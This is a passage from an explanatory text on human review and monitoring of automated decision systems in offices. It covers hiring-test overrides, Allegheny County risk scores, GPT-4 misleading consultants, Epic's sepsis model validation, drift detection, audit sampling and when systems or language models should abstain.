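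An exception here means hiring an applicant while a higher-rated one goes unhired. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies. For example, suppose a manager with ten green applicants, five yellow ones and three vacancies hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow hire counts as eight exceptions, one for each unhired green. Hiring three yellows would have produced the maximum of 30 exceptions, so the rate is 8/30, or 27%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

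The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher hired people who left 6% to 7% sooner, or about a week at the median. The test lengthened job tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

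Some of the firms measured output per hour, and Hoffman and colleagues found no sign there that exceptions raised it, so they had no evidence that managers were choosing people who would work faster but leave sooner. Their data do not include job offers, however, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly seem to have made an exception. The team repeated the analysis using only groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, where this was less likely, and the result held.

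They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence was clearer for reds. Greens passed over for them stayed about 14% longer than the reds did, and yellows about 12% longer. This comparison may make the test look slightly better than it is, because it includes only the passed-over applicants whom a manager later chose to hire.

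Even managers with a high rate of exceptions may have made some good ones. The jobs were also very uniform. Each worker did one task alone, and the test's developers had built it for that kind of work, so it probably seldom missed a decisive fact about an applicant. Managers hiring a head of department could have better reasons to depart from a test, because the job itself may be open to negotiation.

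### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

A computer fault in Pennsylvania produced evidence in favour of human review. Staff on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using public records, including families' past contact with welfare services and the courts. For each child, it predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home and whether someone will call about the child again. Staff see the highest score for any child on the call. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the call gets the label "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

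The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the facts, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores with corrected data and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Most were the same or close, but some differed a lot.

The fault created a natural experiment by accidentally showing staff wrong scores, which researchers could not ethically do on purpose in cases of suspected child abuse. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared calls that had the same displayed score but different correct scores. Staff who simply followed the display would have investigated these calls at the same rate, whatever the correct score. The team had 11,802 calls after excluding those that the law required staff to investigate, those about families already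 under investigation and those without a score.

For displayed scores between 11 and 15, staff did not simply follow the display:

| | Correct score was higher than displayed | All other calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that staff investigated | Almost 60% | About 30% |
| Investigations that led to services for the family | More than half | 15% |

When a call deserved the mandatory label, staff also investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They were less successful when scores were too high, investigating 57% of calls that had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all calls with the label. Some of the decisions to investigate mislabelled calls were probably right, because a call with a correct score of 17 may still deserve a visit.

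The tool changed which calls staff investigated, apparently for the better, so they probably did not get these results by ignoring it and working as before. Among the calls that the corrected model would have labelled mandatory, the share that staff investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it, while the share for all calls stayed at around 45%. The share of investigations that led to new services, or that belonged with a case already open, rose from 37% to 44%.

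Staff had two kinds of information that the live score lacked. They heard the call, which the model never used, and they could open the county's records, where the family history was still correct. Their access to the records makes the result less general than it looks, because the model was supposed to have the same facts and staff were partly making up for a faulty data feed. The study is good evidence that people can catch bad inputs when they can see the originals, but it does not show that they would do as well if the inputs were correct and the families were unlike any in the training data.

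The accident was also not a randomised trial. Families with missing history differed from other families, and staff may have reacted to that history without ever suspecting the score. This hardly matters to an office, provided the right calls get investigated. The selective labels problem also affects the figures on services, which exist only for calls that staff chose to investigate, so they are a weaker check than they seem.

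De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the launch, and staff were about as willing to follow the mandatory label in poor neighbourhoods as in richer ones. But they cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges' overrides widened the racial gap in detention after risk scores were introduced. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

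### Consultants with GPT-4

A risk score is only a number, but a language model also gives reasons, which read as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested how 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group cope with this. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short training session on how to use it.

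About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks that suited the model, such as describing potential customers and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher in quality.

The others had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but notes from interviews with company staff included details that changed how to read the figures. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% found the right answer, compared with about 70% of those given GPT-4 and about 60% of those given both GPT-4 and training. On average, access to GPT-4 lowered the chance of a correct answer by 19 percentage points.

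The consultants with GPT-4 had the same interview notes as everyone else, and most consultants without AI were able to use them, so missing information doesn't explain the errors. The consultants with GPT-4 probably relied on the model's analysis instead of doing their own. It is less clear why the trained group did worse. Training in how to get good answers from the model may have made them more confident in the answers they got.

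The researchers deliberately chose a task on which AI would mislead consultants, so the 19-point loss does not measure how often this happens. The result also reflects GPT-4 as it was in spring 2023. The working paper appeared that September, and Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026. By then, much stronger models were available. A current model might well solve the brand case. Consultants could still make the same mistake on cases that a newer model gets wrong, and people may check less carefully as those cases become rarer.

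Later field research supports parts of this picture. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and other colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. That fits the gains on the shoe task, but the experiment had no task chosen to mislead the model. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo and colleagues, 2025) found that when Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to check GPT-4's answers by questioning it, the model often produced more arguments for the answer it had given, so questioning a model is a poor substitute for checking its answer against the spreadsheet.

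### Too much trust and too little

Psychologists call the consultants' kind of mistake automation bias, the tendency to follow a system despite available evidence that it is wrong. It includes errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a clerk pays the wrong amount because the extractor returned it. It also includes errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a clerk never looks at a forged invoice.

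The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out in their review that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, for example by pilots or doctors, where there is a correct answer that someone could in principle find. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern forecasts, such as sales or students' grades, where even the best method is often wrong. A manager who expects every forecast to be right will soon find a reason to stop using the system.

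In offices, human review is more promising for errors that someone can check now than for predictions that can't be checked until later, unless the reviewer has fresh information about the case. A clerk who doubts an invoice total can check it against the page, but a manager at Zillow who doubted a price forecast could only replace it with another forecast.

### What a reviewer needs

The Allegheny staff did better than the consultants partly because they had to learn the details of each case themselves. They had heard the call, and many had made the same decision for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether people who join after a tool's launch, and never work without it, would catch as many errors. They also suggest that showing the inputs behind each score might have exposed the fault, or discouraged staff from opening the original records. A reviewer who sees only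 the system's account of a case, such as its summary of an interview, cannot notice what the account leaves out. She needs access to the source and a reason to look at it before she accepts the answer. Asking her to write down a provisional decision before she sees the recommendation is one way to give her that reason.

A reviewer who has to approve 100 files in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. If the original takes half an hour to read, she can check only a few properly, and her approval of the others adds little. Research links automation bias to complex tasks and time pressure, among other factors. If the system is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right 98% of the time, so her results will look excellent until the cases change.

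Reviewers also need to learn how their overrides turned out. The recruiters in the hiring study were unlikely to manage the people they hired, so they may rarely have learned which of the people they hired as exceptions left within a month. In lending, selective labels make this feedback one-sided. An officer who approves an applicant against the model's advice eventually sees whether the borrower repays, but he doesn't see whether the applicants he refused would have repaid, so he can go on wrongly refusing people for years.

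Personal impressions are a poor substitute for such records. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer hold. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is the more useful finding for an office that plans to ask its staff whether a system, or their corrections to it, is helping.

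Finally, staff must be able to disagree with the model without making decisions arbitrary. In Allegheny County, they could investigate any low-scoring call without approval, but needed a supervisor's approval to drop one with the mandatory label. About a third of the labelled calls still went without an investigation, so the requirement did not make review a formality. It may also have filtered out weaker reasons for an override. The hiring managers were free to ignore the test, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might do better to limit the number of exceptions each manager can make. A limit suits a steady stream of similar applicants, where true exceptions should be rare. It would be dangerous after a sudden change in the cases, because a manager could use up the allowance in the first week and then have to follow a model that no longer works.

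## Testing and monitoring: finding out that cases have changed

A clerk who reviews 100 files a day would probably not notice if the system's errors rose from four a day to eight, because she sees one file at a time and catches only some of the mistakes. To notice such a change, an office has to count errors. It can start before it uses the system, by testing it on cases from other periods and places, and continue while the system is in use.

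### Splitting the data by date

A random split hides any change over time, so a developer can instead train the system on cases up to a certain date and score it on later ones. Rahman and Tabassum did this with their 1.35 million loans, training a model on those from before 2010 and scoring it separately on each year from 2010 to 2018.

A realistic test uses only what the office would have known at the time. Rahman and Tabassum also tried adjusting the model every year with the previous year's outcomes. This is optimistic for loans that take several years to repay, because in January 2015 a bank doesn't yet know how most of its 2014 loans will end. The online retailer in *Robust Predictive Modeling* learned each outcome only after a year, so its test should leave at least a year between the last training customer and the first test customer. Without that gap, the results look too good because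 the model is trained on more recent outcomes than the retailer could have had.

Splitting the data by date tests only for changes that happened while the data were being collected. None of the retailer's training customers had received the promotion, so no split of their data could have shown its effect. *Robust Predictive Modeling* recommends that developers anticipate likely changes, build datasets that simulate them and report the worst result as well as the average. The retailer could have simulated a different mix of customers by giving more weight to those who buy only at a discount, but this would not have simulated a change in how customers behave.

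As with the retailer's new customers, a lower score on later cases may only mean that the cases are harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, turn the comparison with a freshly trained model into a ratio:

ratio = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

Here A(t, τ) is the accuracy of a model trained on period t and tested on period τ. Suppose a model from 2022 scored 90% on cases from that year and scores 80% on cases from 2025, while a new model trained on 2025 cases scores 82% on them. The ratio is 80/82, or about 0.98. If the new model had enough training cases, about eight of the ten percentage points lost come from harder cases and two from the old model's age.

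Iovine and colleagues found that in American school portraits, the two groups a model has to tell apart overlap more in later decades. Some of the accuracy that Holzinger and Colletti's models lost on such portraits may therefore be due to the later pictures being harder to classify. An office can calculate the ratio only in retrospect, because it requires outcomes from the later period.

### Splitting by office

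A random split also hides differences between branches. To learn how a system will do in a new branch, a developer can train it on all the branches except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each branch.

The spread of the scores is more useful to a buyer than their average. If the new branch is like the tested ones, it is as likely as any of them to be the worst, so the chance that it does worse than all n tested branches is 1/(n + 1). That is 25% after three branches and 5% after 19. A buyer who sees results from only three branches learns little about how bad a fourth could be.

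### A sepsis model that did worse than its developer reported

Epic Systems, a supplier of health-records software, sold a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, many without testing it on their own cases. Diagnosis is not office work, but an office might buy a system in the same way.

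*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold used in the study, it caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised a false alarm in 17% of stays without sepsis. Sepsis occurred in about 70 of every 1,000 stays, so the model would flag about 23 of those and 158 others, which means only about one alert in eight was correct.

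The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic's developers had identified cases from billing records and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the American health authorities and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. The drop to 0.63 may therefore be due more to a wrong objective than to a change in patients. Scoring the model on Michigan's patients under Epic's definition would show how much each contributed.

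*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of differences between hospitals. It includes eleven results for the sepsis model, all below 0.76, with a pooled value of 0.65. Nine came from a single study of one hospital network, where scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so differing definitions probably don't explain that spread. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other symptoms in sicker patients, which would mean that harder cases caused part of the drop in performance.

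A developer's figures can also prove accurate. Epic's index for spotting patients who are getting worse had a pooled score of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. But its model for predicting missed appointments, which is much closer to office work, scored 0.62, compared with a reported 0.77. Patel and colleagues found only two studies of that model, and one covered only people with HIV.

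Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a standard clinical definition, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
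| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version of the sepsis model beat the old one at every site, but a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold of 37 than with its own of 14. The results also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. All four hospital systems had retrained the model locally, so the study can't show how it performs without retraining. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

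The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues also describes a better test, in which both versions would run silently on live patients and nobody would act on the scores. The hospitals could not do this because they relied on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off. An office introducing its first system can usually run this kind of test and see how the system handles its own current cases before any decision depends on it.

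### When the best model on average is worse for most cases

A buyer who compares two systems on new cases can still choose badly by looking only at the overall score. Suppose the new cases fall into two groups:

| | Share of new cases | Accuracy of system A | Accuracy of system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| All cases | 100% | 84% | 79% |

System A wins overall by five points, yet it is the worse choice for 60% of the cases.

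In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in seven tests of image and text classifiers. For each test, they trained hundreds or thousands of models on data from one setting and recorded which cases from a new setting each model got right. Their program, OODSelect, then searched for large sets of new cases on which models with higher scores in the original setting tended to do worse. They used some of the models to find these sets and others to check them.

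In a test on chest X-rays from a new hospital system, models that did better in the original setting also did better on the new images overall (correlation 0.86). But on 55,000 of the 71,433 images, the correlation was −0.60. For instance, models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining. In a test on spotting abusive online comments, models that did better in the original setting tended to do worse on about half of the new comments. This reversal did not appear in randomly chosen sets or in the cases that models most often got wrong, so the sets where it did appear are not just collections of hard cases.

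*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. Those percentages are the sizes of the largest sets OODSelect found in each test with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. At that correlation, better models tended to do worse on the set, but with many exceptions, so the best model didn't necessarily come last. OODSelect also searched for the most unfavourable sets, so the percentages don't show how often a typical buyer would choose badly.

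An office can't easily run OODSelect, which needs many models and the right answers for the new cases, but it can break down its test results by customer type, language or source of document. Small groups will produce some false alarms. If an office tests ten groups at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, it still has a 40% chance of getting at least one false alarm.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

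Once a system is in use, the cheapest thing to monitor is what comes in. Banks have long used the population stability index for this. An office divides its cases into categories and calculates

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where e is the expected share of a category, usually from the training data, and a is its actual share now. Suppose an office used to receive 70% invoices, 20% letters and 10% forms, and now receives 55%, 25% and 20%:

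| Document | Expected (e) | Actual (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.241 | 0.036 |
| Letters | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| Forms | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.069 |

The products add up to about 0.12. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change, so this total is worth checking. But these limits ignore the number of cases. With ten categories and only 50 documents a week, the total would average nearly 0.2 by chance alone.

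The index measures the size of a change but not how much harm it does. If the system gets 99% of invoices, 98% of letters and 90% of forms right, the new mix raises its error rate from 2.1% to about 3.1%. If the mix then moved back, the index measured against the newer mix would again be 0.12, but errors would fall. Rahman and Tabassum therefore track changes in inputs separately from changes in performance.

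A rule change can leave the index at zero. Suppose the company used to require a second signature on invoices above €10,000 and lowers the limit to €5,000 on 1 January. The system, trained on the old rule, keeps sending invoices for €7,000 straight to payment. If invoices between the two limits make up 8% of all documents, the system now mishandles that 8%. The mix is still 70/20/10, so a equals e in every category, ln(a/e) is zero and so is the index. An index of invoice amounts would also stay at zero, because the amounts have not changed.

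Checking each input separately can also miss covariate shift. Half of the invoices may be foreign and half may be large, both before and after a change. If the large ones used to be domestic and are now foreign, the system receives combinations that were rare in its training data, but neither input's index changes.

### Estimating new base rates from a classifier's errors

If outcomes are not yet available, a classifier's own labels can help to estimate how common each outcome has become. The office first uses old cases with known answers to measure how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake. It then counts the labels the classifier gives to new cases and solves for the base rate that would produce them. For two categories,

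q = t × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (t − f)

where q is the share of new cases that get the label, p is the true share, t is the share of true cases that the classifier catches and f is the share of other cases that it labels wrongly.

For example, an office might sort letters with a classifier that recognises 90% of refund claims and mislabels 5% of other letters as claims. If it labels 39% of this month's letters as refund claims, the estimated true share is (0.39 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 40%. With 500 letters, the margin of error is about five points either way, even if the classifier's error rates are known exactly. A classifier that catches 60% of claims and mislabels 40% of other letters would give a margin of about 22 points, because the formula would divide by 0.20 instead of 0.85. Once the office has estimated the new base rate, it can correct the classifier's probabilities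 as in the Amsterdam example.

The method assumes label shift, in which refund claims and other letters look as they did before. Suppose refund claims are still 10% of the post, but a new product brings complaints that resemble them and f rises to 20%. The classifier now labels 27% of letters as refund claims, and the formula, still using the old f, gives an estimate of about 26% for the true share. The office would then prepare for far more refund claims than it will receive.

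### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A well-calibrated classifier is right on 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% confidence, so its average confidence over a batch estimates its accuracy on that batch. An office can check calibration on held-out cases, then average the confidence on each new batch and look for a fall.

Suppose the classifier gives 99% confidence to 600 of 1,000 documents, 95% to 300 and 70% to 100. The average confidence, 94.9%, is the estimated accuracy. If the counts next month are 400, 300 and 300, the estimate falls to 89.1%, so the office should expect about twice as many errors. A variant uses a confidence threshold set on held-out cases. If the classifier gets 94% of those cases right, the office picks the threshold that 94% of them exceed. The share of new cases above the threshold is the estimate of the new accuracy.

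Both versions assume that the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same on new cases, and it often doesn't. The classifiers trained on the tobacco archive gave high confidence scores to documents that fitted none of their categories, so this method would not have shown that every label was wrong. The method works best when the new cases include more of the kinds that were already difficult for the classifier, and it can fail badly on cases of a new kind.

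### Disagreement between models

Models that learned from the same cases tend to agree on similar cases, and may differ on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this in a monitoring method called D3M, which works in three steps:

1. Developers train a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each case. Drawing from that range produces many slightly different versions of the model's answers.
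2. They draw repeated batches from held-out cases. For each batch, they calculate how often each version disagrees with the main model and record the highest rate. The right answers are not needed for this.
3. In use, the monitor does the same with each batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate exceeds, say, 90% of those recorded earlier.

If 90% of the held-out batches of 50 had at most ten disagreements and a new batch has 14, the monitor raises an alarm. With this setting, about one batch in ten will trigger an alarm even if nothing has changed. An office that checks weekly would get about five false alarms a year.

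Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew that a model's performance had dropped. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm after seeing 50 new cases:

| Method | Heart disease records | Small photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the classifier's outputs on old and new cases | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Train a classifier to tell old cases from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
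| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

D3M did about as well as Detectron on the slides and somewhat worse on the heart records and photographs, but it has the practical advantage of needing neither the training data nor further training once the system is in use. Its detection rate on the heart records varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. With only ten new cases, it caught 38% of the changes in the heart records and 40% in the photographs.

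The team also tested whether D3M would avoid raising alarms when a change did not harm accuracy. A model trained on records from before 2018 to predict deaths in hospital lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell clearly and D3M detected the change. None of these tests involved office files.

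An office can't add a new last layer to a closed model it has bought, but it can run a second system on the same cases and count how often the two disagree. Whenever they give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. If they disagree on 9% of cases, their average error rate is at least 4.5%. The count doesn't include cases where both systems give the same wrong answer.

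### Why inputs alone cannot reveal every harmful change

A system's accuracy depends on which cases arrive and on how often its answer is right for each kind of case:

accuracy = Σ P(x) × P(Y = f(x) | x), summed over all possible files x

A monitor without outcomes receives the files x and the answers f(x), but not the right answers Y. If the signature rule changes and the invoices do not, the monitor receives the same data as before. D3M would raise an alarm on one batch in ten, as it does when nothing has changed, and no other calculation on the same data could do better. Nguyen and colleagues' guarantees therefore rest on assumptions about how the cases and the right answers change together.

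The signature rule is written down, so someone could tell the people who run the system about it. But a court may gradually change its attitude, or buyers may start paying less for the same house, without any announcement. To find such changes, an office needs some recent cases for which it knows the right answers.

### Checking a random sample

In an audit, staff draw cases at random, decide each one from the original documents without seeing the system's answer, and count how often the system was wrong. The sample has to include cases the system approved or passed over as well as those it flagged.

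Suppose the normal error rate is 4% and the office wants to know if it doubles. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of cases it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.04]² ≈ 190

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. In 190 cases, the office would normally find seven or eight errors, or about 15 if the error rate doubled. It should raise the alarm at 13 errors. The true chance of detection is slightly below 80%, because errors come in whole numbers.

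An office that checks 20 cases a week needs nearly ten weeks to reach the 190 required to detect a rise from 4% to 8%. Smaller changes take much longer to find. A rise from 4% to 6% requires about 680 cases, and a rise to 5% about 2,560. These figures assume that the office knows the old rate of 4% precisely. If that rate comes from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs about 435 cases to detect a rise to 8%. An office that repeats the test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it may want a stricter threshold.

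Random samples are weak at finding trouble in a small group. Suppose the error rate on foreign invoices, which are 5% of all documents, jumps from 10% to 50%. The overall rate rises by only two points, and a sample of 190 contains about ten such invoices. The office can deliberately check more of them and then weight each group by its true share:

overall error rate = Σ (group's share of all cases) × (group's error rate in the audit)

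Input monitoring is useful here even though it cannot prove harm, because it suggests which groups to check more closely.

Audits work well for invoices because the auditor can find the right answer on the page. Where the answer is a matter of opinion, as with welfare applications, two auditors should each decide some of the same files to show how often they disagree. An audit cannot show whether applicants who were refused loans would have repaid them.

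### Outcomes that arrive late

Lenders and retailers eventually learn many outcomes, but their newest cases always look different from older ones because the outcomes have had less time to appear. If 1% of loans default within six months and 5% default in the end, a 1% default rate among six-month-old loans is normal. A bank should compare that rate with the rate for earlier loans at the same age. Early signs such as missed first payments let the bank detect a change sooner, provided they still predict defaults.

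An office may also have outcomes for recent cases that its model never scored. From October 2013, just after the retailer built its model, the first customers who had joined during the promotion reached the end of their first year. By scoring these customers after the fact, the company could have found the fall in accuracy about a year before it had outcomes for the customers it was then scoring. Even earlier, it could have compared the promotion customers' first-month data with that of the customers used to train the model.

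Acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If a retailer sends a discount to everyone its model expects to lose, some of them will stay, and the model will appear to have been wrong. In hospitals, acting on a prediction can instead make it look correct. Wong and colleagues warn in their 2026 study that an alert may prompt a clinician to order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. A retailer can avoid the problem by sending no discount to a small random group and measuring accuracy on them, but a hospital could not ethically withhold treatment in the same way.

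### Changes to a vendor's model

An office's error rate can change because of distribution shift, but also because the system itself has changed while the cases stayed the same. A vendor that runs a language model on its own computers can replace the model, edit its hidden instructions or alter its search software without telling customers.

To tell whether the cases or the system has changed, an office can keep a fixed set of cases with agreed answers and run them through the system every week. Because these cases stay the same, a lasting change in the answers suggests that the system has changed. The office should first run the set several times to learn how much the answers normally vary.

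Suppose the set has 300 cases, and since last week the system has got 18 cases wrong that it used to get right and corrected 6 earlier mistakes. If its underlying accuracy were the same, each of those 24 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this heavily towards new mistakes would occur only about 1% of the time. Looking at individual cases also shows what kind of work has suffered, which the overall score would not. The vendor must not train on the set, and the office has to update the agreed answers whenever its own rules change, because otherwise a vendor's improvement can look like a fault.

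## Limiting errors: abstaining, referring cases and updating the model

If an office learns from an audit that its system now makes twice as many errors, the quickest remedy is usually to have the system pass doubtful cases to staff while developers update the model. If that is not enough, managers can restrict the system to the work it does well, or have staff decide cases by hand until someone fixes the system.

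### Deciding fewer cases

A system abstains when it declines to decide a case. A classifier that gives a confidence with each answer can abstain whenever the confidence is below a threshold. With a higher threshold, it decides a smaller share of the cases and, if its confidence is accurate, gets fewer of those wrong.

In the earlier example of estimating accuracy from confidence, a classifier gave 99% confidence to 600 of 1,000 documents, 95% to 300 and 70% to 100. Suppose those figures are accurate and staff get 3% of documents wrong:

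| Documents the system decides | Share decided | System's errors | Error rate among them | Errors including staff's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 51 | 5.1% | 51 |
| Those with at least 95% confidence | 90% | 21 | 2.3% | 24 |
| Those with 99% confidence | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 18 |
| None | 0% | 0 | | 30 |

Referring the 100 most doubtful documents to staff prevents 27 errors. Referring another 300 prevents only six more, and referring the rest adds errors, because the system makes fewer errors than the staff on the easiest documents.

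### When to refer a case

Whether a referral is worthwhile depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let c be the system's confidence, L the cost of an error, h the chance that a person gets the case wrong and r the cost of the person's time. The office should refer the case if

(1 − c) × L > h × L + r

The system refers a case to a person when the expected loss from deciding it itself is greater than the expected loss from referring it. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100, a review counts as a loss of 6, and people make errors in 3% of cases. The expected loss from a referral is then 3 + 6 = 9. At 90% confidence, the system's expected loss is 10, so the case goes to a person. At 95% it is 5, so the system decides. The threshold is 91%, where the two expected losses are equal.

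Under this rule, the office refers only the 100 documents with 70% confidence. Referring the next 300 would prevent six errors and save 600, but it would cost 1,800 in staff time.

Dividing the rule by L shows that referring a hard case to a person is worthwhile only if the person's error rate is lower than the system's by more than r/L, which is six percentage points here. If the system has a 30% chance of being wrong and an experienced clerk has a 25% chance, the difference is only five points, so the office should leave the case to the system or pay for a better investigation.

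Some errors also cost more than others. Suppose a wrongly approved benefit costs 100 and a wrongly refused one costs 500, because the family may fall behind on its rent. The threshold stays at 91% for approvals but rises to 95.8% for refusals.

Referrals can overwhelm staff when the cases change. In the earlier example, the number of documents with 70% confidence rose from 100 to 300 the next month, so the same threshold would send three times as many to staff. If staff have time to review only 150, they must delay the rest or rush, and rushing raises h. An office needs spare reviewers or a plan for deciding which referrals can wait.

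### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar cases

The rule works only if the confidence is accurate. Suppose the system reports 95% confidence on a new kind of document but gets only 70% right. It decides these documents itself because their expected loss appears to be 5. The true figure is 30, which is 21 more than the loss of 9 from a referral. The classifiers trained on the tobacco archive were overconfident in this way, and many of the documents that fitted none of their categories would pass a threshold of 91%.

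Raising the confidence threshold is a poor remedy because it sends many familiar documents to staff and still misses the most confident mistakes. An office can instead refer cases by rules that don't depend on confidence, such as referring the first ten invoices from any new supplier, but these rules catch only the kinds of novelty that somebody anticipated. Staff also need to check some of the cases the system decided, because a confident mistake never appears among the referrals.

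### Whether language models abstain when they should

A language model's confidence is harder to measure. The model assigns a probability to each token, but it can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of one sentence is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. An office can ask the model to state its confidence, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Agreement is a useful sign that an answer is right, but a model that has learned an outdated rule may repeat it every time.

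*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no known answer, left out necessary facts or rested on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

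*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to how developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model maximises its expected score by always guessing. Suppose a wrong answer instead loses three points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect p − 3(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 75%. This penalty has the same purpose as the error cost in the referral rule.

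OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions, illustrate the argument:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 76% | 54% |

The newer model gets slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini, but at the costs used above, 100 questions would cost an office about 3,070 with the newer model and 7,500 with o4-mini. These figures assume that staff would get only 3% of the referred questions wrong, which is optimistic for questions this hard.

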